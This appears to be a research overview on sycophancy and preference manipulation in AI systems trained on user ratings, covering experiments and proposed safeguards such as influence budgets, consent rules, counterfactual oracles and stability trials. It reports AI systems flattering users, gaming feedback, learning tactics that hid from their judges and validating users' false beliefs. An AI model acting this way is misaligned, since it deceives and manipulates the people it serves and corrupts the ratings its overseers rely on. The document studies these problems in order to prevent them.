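Participants also rated the endorsing replies about 9% to 15% higher in quality and were more willing to use the system again. Telling them a reply came from an AI rather than a person made them trust it less but did not reduce its effect on their judgement.

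These experiments had no neutral condition, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval, so they cannot separate the effect of flattery from that of criticism. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did include a neutral chatbot. People who used a flattering chatbot for three weeks were not significantly more certain of their views than people who used the neutral one. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, one flattering conversation about a conflict did not make them blame the other person more. Some of the effect Cheng and colleagues found may therefore come from the criticism.

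People tend to prefer flattery even when they can try the alternatives. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk to three unlabelled chatbots, one flattering, one neutral and one challenging, and choose one to continue with. People picked the flattering one in 54.6% of the choices, mostly because they felt it understood them and was easy to talk to.

People can recognise flattery when researchers ask about it, but an ordinary thumbs-up button doesn't collect that judgement. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.3 standard deviations higher on sycophancy than less sycophantic ones.

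A newer test suggests that the reward for extra flattery may level off. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini different instructions. They then had 200 people discuss political topics with it and 198 others use it to improve their emails.

| Instructions to the model | Agrees with the user's stated view | Accuracy when the user pushes back |
|---|---|---|
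| Put accuracy before agreement | 54.8% | 81.9% |
| None | 71.7% | 59.6% |
| Agree and validate | 89.5% | 8.7% |

People found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others. But their ratings did not differ detectably between the uninstructed model and the two versions instructed to flatter, one mildly and one strongly. These results would give a company that trained its model on user satisfaction a reason not to make it more accurate, but no clear reason to make it more flattering than it already was. With only about 50 people per version in each study, though, modest differences could easily have gone undetected.

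That fits what *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found when it compared models released over time, which was no substantial trend towards greater sycophancy.

### Using ratings more carefully

The simplest remedy is to give ratings less weight. In Meta's test, lowering the weight cut the gain in Love reactions to about a third and the loss in helpfulness to a quarter, and the researchers saw none of the repeated goodbyes. Han and colleagues also suggest rewarding Love reactions only when a reply scores well on helpfulness, so that a misplaced "bye" would earn no reward, but they left this for future work.

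OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the GPT-4o update, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This might well discourage flattery that users come to regret. But it also lengthens the horizon, and Carroll and colleagues' theorem gives conditions under which a long horizon makes it optimal to change the person. A user who has grown dependent on a chatbot may be very satisfied with it. This risk doesn't arise from OpenAI's other promises, to test for sycophancy before releases and to block a launch over a model's behaviour even when user metrics look good.

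Another option is to replace raw ratings with a preference model trained to predict which answers people prefer. Sharma, McCain and colleagues compared the two at Anthropic in *Who's in Charge?* (2026). They looked for conversations with Claude that might distort users' beliefs or lead them to hand over moral judgements and personal decisions. Users gave these conversations a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

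The researchers then tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited problematic answers, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 produce 32 answers to each, and used the preference model to pick the best. Stronger selection barely changed the rate of problematic answers. The preference model therefore avoided most of the bias in the raw ratings, but it did not correct the behaviour. The prompts were artificial, and the researchers did not retrain Claude on the selected answers.

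Changing what raters can see may work better when the problem is that facts are hidden from them. People who saw the labels that Smith and colleagues added to a manipulative chatbot's messages also judged the chatbot less reliable and its advice more biased. Ratings from users who see such labels might penalise manipulation. However, Smith and colleagues did not train a model on such ratings, and a model trained on them could learn tactics that the labels miss, as the booking chatbot learned tactics that its judges missed.

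### How thin is the evidence that models change what people like?

None of these studies shows a model learning from real people's ratings to change those people's preferences. Williams and colleagues call their own results "feedback gaming" rather than "tampering", because they think "tampering" suits deeper and more lasting changes, such as those in preferences or values. Their booking chatbot did try to change what users wanted, but the users were simulated and the conversations had only two turns.

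The closest evidence from people comes from the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues. Its 1,364 participants either talked to a chatbot about personal matters every other day or used none. Participants generally preferred advice from friends and family to the chatbot's, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale for users of the flattering chatbot than for users of the neutral one. Users of the flattering chatbot also rated their satisfaction with their social lives slightly lower, at 5.51 compared with 5.70, though they spent no less time with other people.

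These shifts are small, and part of the first may be a reasonable response to a chatbot that people found more helpful. The researchers also told the chatbot to flatter, so the study does not show that training would teach a chatbot to produce this effect. It does show that an incentive to produce it could exist, since a person who comes to prefer a chatbot's advice is likely to keep using the chatbot.

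Records of ordinary use provide a little more evidence. Sharma and colleagues examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude and describe a group of about 50 cases in which users came to believe elaborate conspiracy theories or other false stories that Claude had validated. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with signs of such false beliefs received more approval than average, as we would expect from Bob's case. But the records don't show what these users would have believed without Claude, and they concern beliefs about facts more than values. In the 1.5 million conversations, the researchers found no evidence that Claude had distorted anyone's value judgements. Their method could detect this only if the user recognised the harm and said so in the same conversation, so it would miss anyone who was content with the change.

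A direct test would train a model on real people's ratings over many conversations and compare their later preferences with those of a control group. Williams and colleagues say that even their own experiment would be very costly to run with real users and might be unethical. They tried training over conversations of up to ten turns, where the theory predicts a stronger incentive to influence people. The training was too unstable to produce much more harm than training over one or two turns had, so that prediction remains untested even on simulated users.

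## Which replacement assumptions can be defended?

The four fixes rely on conditions that reward programs usually meet and people often don't, so designers who want a similar guarantee for a person need a different assumption. At least six candidates exist, and they differ in what they would guarantee, how far anyone could check them, and when they fail.

### Acting only when every possible self agrees

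Carroll and colleagues propose a rule that avoids picking a judge. The system may act only if every version of the person who could come to exist would at least accept the result in place of inaction. Let EU_θ(π) be the total score that policy π earns, on average, when cognitive state θ does the scoring. The policy is unambiguously desirable if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing) for every reachable θ.

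Doing nothing always passes this test, so the test alone would let a system stay idle when it could help. Carroll and colleagues therefore also require Pareto efficiency. One policy beats another if it scores at least as well under every cognitive state and better under at least one. The system must choose a passing policy that no other passing policy beats.

The rule guarantees that no version of the person expects, by their own standards, to do worse than if the system did not exist. It also never adds natural Bob's points to influenced Bob's, so designers don't have to decide how much a point from one is worth compared with a point from the other.

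In Bob's case, the rule permits nothing. If the system shows him conspiracy content at n of H steps, the totals are:

- natural Bob: 10(H − n) − 100n = 10H − 110n
- influenced Bob: 100n − 100(H − n) = 200n − 100H

Whenever n is above zero, natural Bob's total is below the 10H he gives to inaction, so he vetoes even a single exposure. Diana's trainer has the same payoffs and never nudges her.

*Constructive Alignment* objects that the rule would often recommend inaction. The objection is fair when a person's possible selves disagree about everything the system can do. But when they agree on something, the rule can even allow persuasion. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Taylor would prefer cooking after becoming a cook and teaching after becoming a teacher, but every version of Taylor ranks staying stuck last, so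 the rule allows an assistant to talk Taylor into either career.

A bigger problem appears when the system can also do something harmless, such as show Bob a recipe, which leaves him natural. Natural Bob rates this 12 and influenced Bob rates it −90, so both prefer it to inaction. Over 56 steps, natural Bob rates 55 recipes and one piece of conspiracy content at 55 × 12 − 100 = 560, the same as 56 steps of inaction. Influenced Bob prefers this mixture to recipes alone. The mixture passes the unanimity test, and no other passing policy beats it. The rule protects each self only against a net loss, so a system can still influence Bob if it offsets the harm with unrelated benefits.

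The rule also allows the assistant to make Charlie anxious about dehydration, because every version of Charlie would rather drink two units of water than one. A Charlie who aims for three is anxious whichever outcome he is scoring, so his anxiety doesn't affect the comparison.

To check whether a policy passes, designers need to know how a person would score it in cognitive states they may never have been in. Carroll and colleagues suggest learning these scores from other people who are already in those states, which assumes that different people can share a cognitive state. The designers of a recommender could ask existing conspiracy theorists what they want instead of converting Bob to find out, but Bob might have become a different kind of conspiracy theorist. The test also gets harder to pass as a system becomes more persuasive, because the policy has to satisfy more possible versions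 of the person. If a tutor could turn a pupil into someone who despised learning, every lesson would also have to be acceptable to that hypothetical pupil.

### A budget for influence

*Constructive Alignment* proposes allowing some influence and limiting the amount. Let π be the system's policy and π₀ a baseline policy. The gap between them at step t is

Δ(t) = d(average θ_t under π, average θ_t under π₀),

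where d measures the distance between two preference states. A policy is acceptable only if

Δ(t) ≤ δ_max at every step, and Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B.

Unlike a path-specific objective, these limits cover accidental influence as well as motivated influence. They also don't require designers to decide which of Bob's views is correct. A rough limit on influence could be useful even though no exact threshold is right, just as a speed limit is.

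As written, though, the formula has two gaps. First, it compares averages. Suppose natural Bob counts as 0 and influenced Bob as 1, with δ_max set to 0.1 and B to 5 over 100 steps. A system could turn a random one in twenty users into conspiracy theorists for the whole period and stay within both limits, because the average difference would be 0.05 at each step and 5 in total. Comparing individuals would fix this, but nobody can observe what a particular user would have thought under the baseline.

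Second, the formula counts a lasting change again at every step. If one lesson permanently puts a pupil 0.05 ahead of the baseline, the tutor uses up the same budget of 5 in 100 steps. After that, the tutor would have to let the pupil forget the lesson to stay within the budget.

Much therefore depends on the baseline. *Constructive Alignment* suggests minimal intervention as the baseline in some settings and a human tutor in education, but leaves others to choose the baseline, the distance measure and both limits. A company could choose its current feed as the baseline and so count its current influence as zero. A regulator could choose life without the system, but that baseline might stop an AI tutor from teaching much. The paper acknowledges that a no-intervention baseline is a poor standard where people's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination, since helping them may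 mean changing those preferences.

Users could set the limits themselves, which seems the most defensible arrangement for private matters. They would have to do it before the system influenced them, because Bob would willingly raise his limits once it had influenced him.

Designers would also have to decide when to measure the effect. The average effect of the AI conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues studied would exceed a 5-point cap if measured immediately afterwards, but would fall well within it if measured months later.

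### Letting people decide how they want to change

A person's own wishes about how to change, or meta-preferences, could settle which influence is acceptable. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) argues that no ethics of preference change can do without them. It also argues that designers can't avoid meta-preferences by serving idealized preferences, such as those a person would have if better informed, because the requirements that define an idealized preference, such as being informed, are themselves meta-preferences.

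The best argument for this approach is that it can distinguish Bob from Diana, which their payoffs cannot do. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) describes people who dislike exercise and dislike that about themselves. If Diana is like this when she is tired, her trainer has a reason to nudge her. Natural Bob doesn't wish he believed conspiracy theories. The paper also argues that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary ones. Walking past a fast-food restaurant can change what someone wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy.

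Designers still have to choose when to ask the person. *Constructive Alignment* includes a constraint called reflective endorsement, which limits how dissatisfied a person may be when they look back on the whole course of events with their final preferences. If the system converts Bob and keeps showing him the content, influenced Bob is fully satisfied, so the constraint allows it.

| Whose consent counts | Bob, starting natural | Bob, starting influenced | Diana, if she wishes she liked exercise | Derek, the reluctant poet |
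|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person beforehand | Refuses | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| The person afterwards | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Refuses |
| Both | Refuses | Accepts | Accepts | Refuses |

Sharma et al. and Cheng et al. found that people approved of potentially harmful replies, which is some reason to distrust consent given afterwards. But people might be more careful if someone asked them directly whether they wanted to change.

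Requiring consent both before and after a change gives the most plausible answers in the table, but it fails when the system has influenced the person before first asking for consent. It may also be too strict about changes that nobody can judge in advance. *Solutions to preference manipulation* notes that chronic illness can alter a person's meta-preferences, and someone who has just fallen ill may not yet know what they will come to care about.

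More information may not resolve a conflict between the earlier and later answers. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) distinguishes people who learn what they wanted all along from people whose values change through drift, choice or transformation. In the second case, the new preferences are no better informed or more rational than the old ones.

Carroll and colleagues suggest a formal version in which each reward function also scores changes from one cognitive state to another. Natural Bob could then object to his conversion itself, whatever the system shows him. But influenced Bob could give the same conversion a high score, and designers would again have to choose which Bob's reward function to use.

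### Judging how the change came about

Another approach is to judge how preferences change and leave open whether the new ones are better. In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a workshop abstract, Nora Ammann argues that some changes in values are legitimate and others are not. On this view, an AI system should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones.

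Ammann illustrates the difference with people who come to love jazz. One suspects he is missing something and spends weeks listening closely until he appreciates it. Another joins a cult that uses coercive persuasion and drugs to make its members love jazz. Both end up with the same taste, so the objection to the cult must concern how the change happened. Ammann provisionally judges such changes by how far the person directed them and could have slowed, stopped or redirected them. Someone who picks up a love of jazz from a recommender falls in between.

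A workable test of this kind would protect Bob without requiring designers to take a position on his politics. It would also count against holding people to their old values. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* warns that widely used assistants could create feedback loops that tie a whole society to values that are becoming obsolete. *Moral Change or Noise?* adds that people will trust an AI less if it misses legitimate changes in their moral views.

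The test is hard to state precisely enough for a machine. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) tries to make manipulation measurable. It defines manipulation as deliberately undermining honesty, transparency and a person's autonomy, whereas rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence survives the person's scrutiny. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers disagree about how to tell harmful manipulation from legitimate influence.

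Philosophers often say that manipulation bypasses a person's reason. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) finds that this criterion covers clear cases, such as an AI that guilt-trips someone into donating to charity, but misses other manipulation. The criterion also counts harmless influence as manipulation, because people often accept what others tell them, or pick the option they recognise, without deliberating, and doing so can be reasonable.

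Definitions of manipulation that require a deliberate act also fail to cover accidental harm. A recommender trained with a path-specific objective has no incentive to change its readers' opinions, so it would not count as manipulating them even if it radicalized them by accident.

The part of a good process that concerns the factual beliefs behind a person's preferences is easier to formalize. *Constructive Alignment* proposes a constraint called epistemic integrity, which requires that the expected error in each of these beliefs be no larger after the system acts than before. Where good evidence exists, designers could check this by scoring people's forecasts against what happens. The constraint matters because correcting a belief can change a preference, as the same researchers found in earlier work with students who held mistaken theories about education.

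This constraint would stop the recommender from converting Bob with false stories. If the recommender used true but one-sided stories, the constraint would help only if designers also tracked his belief about how typical those stories are. It would not stop a companion chatbot that says nothing false from making someone attached to it.

Ammann's test also has awkward cases. Alice deliberately gave up some of her ability to change course when she asked her assistant to refuse her future orders of unhealthy food. Most people would probably accept that arrangement, at least if it had a time limit.

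No existing definition seems ready to serve as a training objective. Designers can still require a system to follow procedures that an auditor can easily check, such as disclosing what it is trying to achieve, asking users before a long programme of persuasion and letting them leave. A system could follow all of these procedures and still influence someone badly.

### Asking people the system has not reached

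Designers could also arrange for feedback to come only from people the system has not influenced. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, developed a version of this for oracles, which are AI systems that only answer questions. An oracle can still manipulate people through its answers, so their "counterfactual oracle" earns reward only when nobody reads what it wrote:

1. The oracle gives an answer o, which predicts some quantity F, such as a company's future profit.
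2. With a small probability, an erasure occurs. The answer stays hidden from everyone, and an automatic system later compares it with the true value and pays the reward.
3. Otherwise the oracle receives zero and shuts down, and people read the answer only after that.

One suitable reward is

I_E × −(F − o)²,

where I_E is 1 if an erasure occurs and 0 if it doesn't. The best answer is the average value of F when nobody has read the prediction. The oracle gains nothing by manipulating its readers, because it receives nothing whenever it has any.

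Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. If the prediction was erased before anyone saw it, the company earned its ordinary profit. If people saw the prediction, the company earned 70% of its ordinary profit plus 60% of the predicted profit. For a company with an ordinary profit of 6, publishing a prediction of 6 raised the actual profit to 7.8. The network learned to predict the ordinary profits almost perfectly. By contrast, an oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published predictions would do best to predict 10.5 for this company, because publishing that prediction would raise the actual profit to 10.5 (0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5).

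The same design could estimate what Bob would think without the recommender. The system would predict his opinions a month ahead and earn reward only if it had stayed silent for that month, so it would gain nothing by changing him. Designers could then use its predictions as the baseline for a path-specific objective or an influence budget. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the imagined world the system uses for planning. This avoids withholding real answers, but the predictions are only as accurate as the system's model of what people do when they have read nothing.

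The design is harder to use when people have to judge the system's messages, because raters have to read a message to rate it and may be persuaded by it. Looking up a profit automatically avoids this problem. Designers could instead ask raters about general policies, such as whether to show conspiracy content to people who have not asked for it. The answers would be less open to persuasion but also less specific.

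Silence also has to last as long as the effect designers want to measure. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against putting the same question to a second oracle after an erasure, because the first oracle's prediction would then have to account for people reading the second one's answer. Each new message in a conversation acts like that second answer. If designers withheld each day's messages independently with 5% probability, a silent month would almost never occur, so they would have to withhold the system from some people altogether.

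Those people would not stay unreached for long. Suppose a quarter of the population uses a system, and everyone talks regularly to ten others chosen at random. Only about 6% of non-users (0.75 to the power of 10) would have no regular contact with a user. If half the population used it, only about 0.1% would. Friendships are not random, so some communities would stay isolated for longer, but their members might be poor judges of what everyone else wants.

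An archive of opinions collected before release avoids this problem, since no later system can change what people have already said. But a system that relied on the archive for decades could hold people to outdated values, as *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* warns. Raters the system has not reached are therefore most useful when the system is new and few people use it.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, does not need unreached people. It can choose only from a short list of answers that its designers already consider safe. A therapy service could work this way if clinicians approved every possible reply. However, Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that answers that are safe individually may be dangerous in combination, and a course of therapy combines hundreds of replies.

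### Deploying only where influence proves harmless

The remaining candidate is stability, the assumption that a system is unlikely to do harm through influence it has no motive to exert. Path-specific objectives depend on this assumption, but designers could test it and deploy a system only where they found no harm.

Its main advantage is that it requires designers to collect evidence about real people before release, and one clearly bad result is enough to stop it. The simulated recommender that Farquhar and colleagues used would fail if designers counted drifting preferences as harm. The growing attachment that Kirk and colleagues measured would also count against releasing a warm companion chatbot.

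A good result is much less conclusive. If a trial of n people finds nobody harmed, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 3,000 participants, that is one person in a thousand, or 100,000 people in a service with 100 million users. This calculation also assumes that researchers can recognise harm. They could count hospital admissions, but they cannot tell which participants would have kept their old opinions without the system.

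The result also applies only to the kind of system tested. Farquhar and colleagues note that anything an agent could deliberately manipulate is unstable under some possible behaviour. A recommender may behave differently after retraining, so designers would need to repeat the trial after major updates. Each trial would also need to last as long as people normally use the product, which could be years for a companion chatbot.

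Finally, someone has to decide what counts as harm. Parents and teachers would probably agree on this for a spelling tutor, but people may disagree about whether a political news feed is harming its users or educating them. Designers would again be choosing between people's earlier and later views.

The assumption is therefore easiest to defend for narrow products that people use briefly. *Constructive Alignment* similarly argues that safeguards should increase with a system's influence, so systems that persist and personalize need stronger guarantees than those with small, passing effects. Holding AI to this standard would exclude, or at least delay, many of its most popular uses. A company might reasonably object that people already choose newspapers, friends and therapists without a trial of how each will change them. The objection is weaker for a system that millions of people use at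 once, because its mistakes can change them all in the same way.

### Which of them work together

Unreached raters and stability trials complement each other. If feedback comes only from people the system cannot reach, the system gains nothing from changing its users, but it may still change them by accident, and a stability trial measures those accidental changes. Without unreached raters, a good trial result would be less reassuring, because further training could teach the system to influence users in ways the trial had missed.

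Consent and process also support each other. Ammann's test does not show which changes a person would welcome, but the person can say. Their consent means little if the system has already shaped their answer, so consent needs rules about how the system may ask. Someone starting therapy has a version of both, because they agree to try to change, know roughly how the therapist will go about it, and can stop attending.

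*Constructive Alignment* combines several constraints, which together handle the familiar examples better than any one does alone. The table is based on the assumption that Bob's conversion depends on false claims and that Diana's nudges and Derek's encouragement do not.

| Influence | Endorsement at the end | Influence budget | Epistemic integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Converting Bob | Allows | Depends on the budget | Forbids |
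| Nudging Diana | Allows | Same answer as for Bob | Allows |
| Pushing Derek into poetry | Forbids | Depends on the budget | Allows |

If designers measure distance by how people score the system's actions, Bob's change and Diana's are the same size. A budget small enough to protect Bob therefore also stops the trainer from helping Diana. The other two constraints together forbid Bob's conversion and Derek's career in poetry but allow Diana's nudges. They still allow a system to change what someone cares about without deceiving them, as long as the person ends up content. A budget would limit such changes, but it would also limit some welcome ones.

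Other combinations conflict. Unanimity lets Diana veto nudges when she is tired, even if she wishes she liked exercise, so designers cannot honour both the veto and the wish. Unreached raters may disapprove of a change the person has freely chosen. If someone decides to join a religion and asks an assistant for help, the opinions of people who have never considered it are a poor reason to refuse. Unreached raters are better suited to training an assistant's general behaviour than to overruling a particular person's choice.

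The two most promising assumptions both require people the system has not influenced, as raters for one and as the control group in a stability trial for the other. There are plenty of these people before release but fewer with every month of wide use, so a company that waits for signs of harm before collecting this evidence may no longer be able to collect it.
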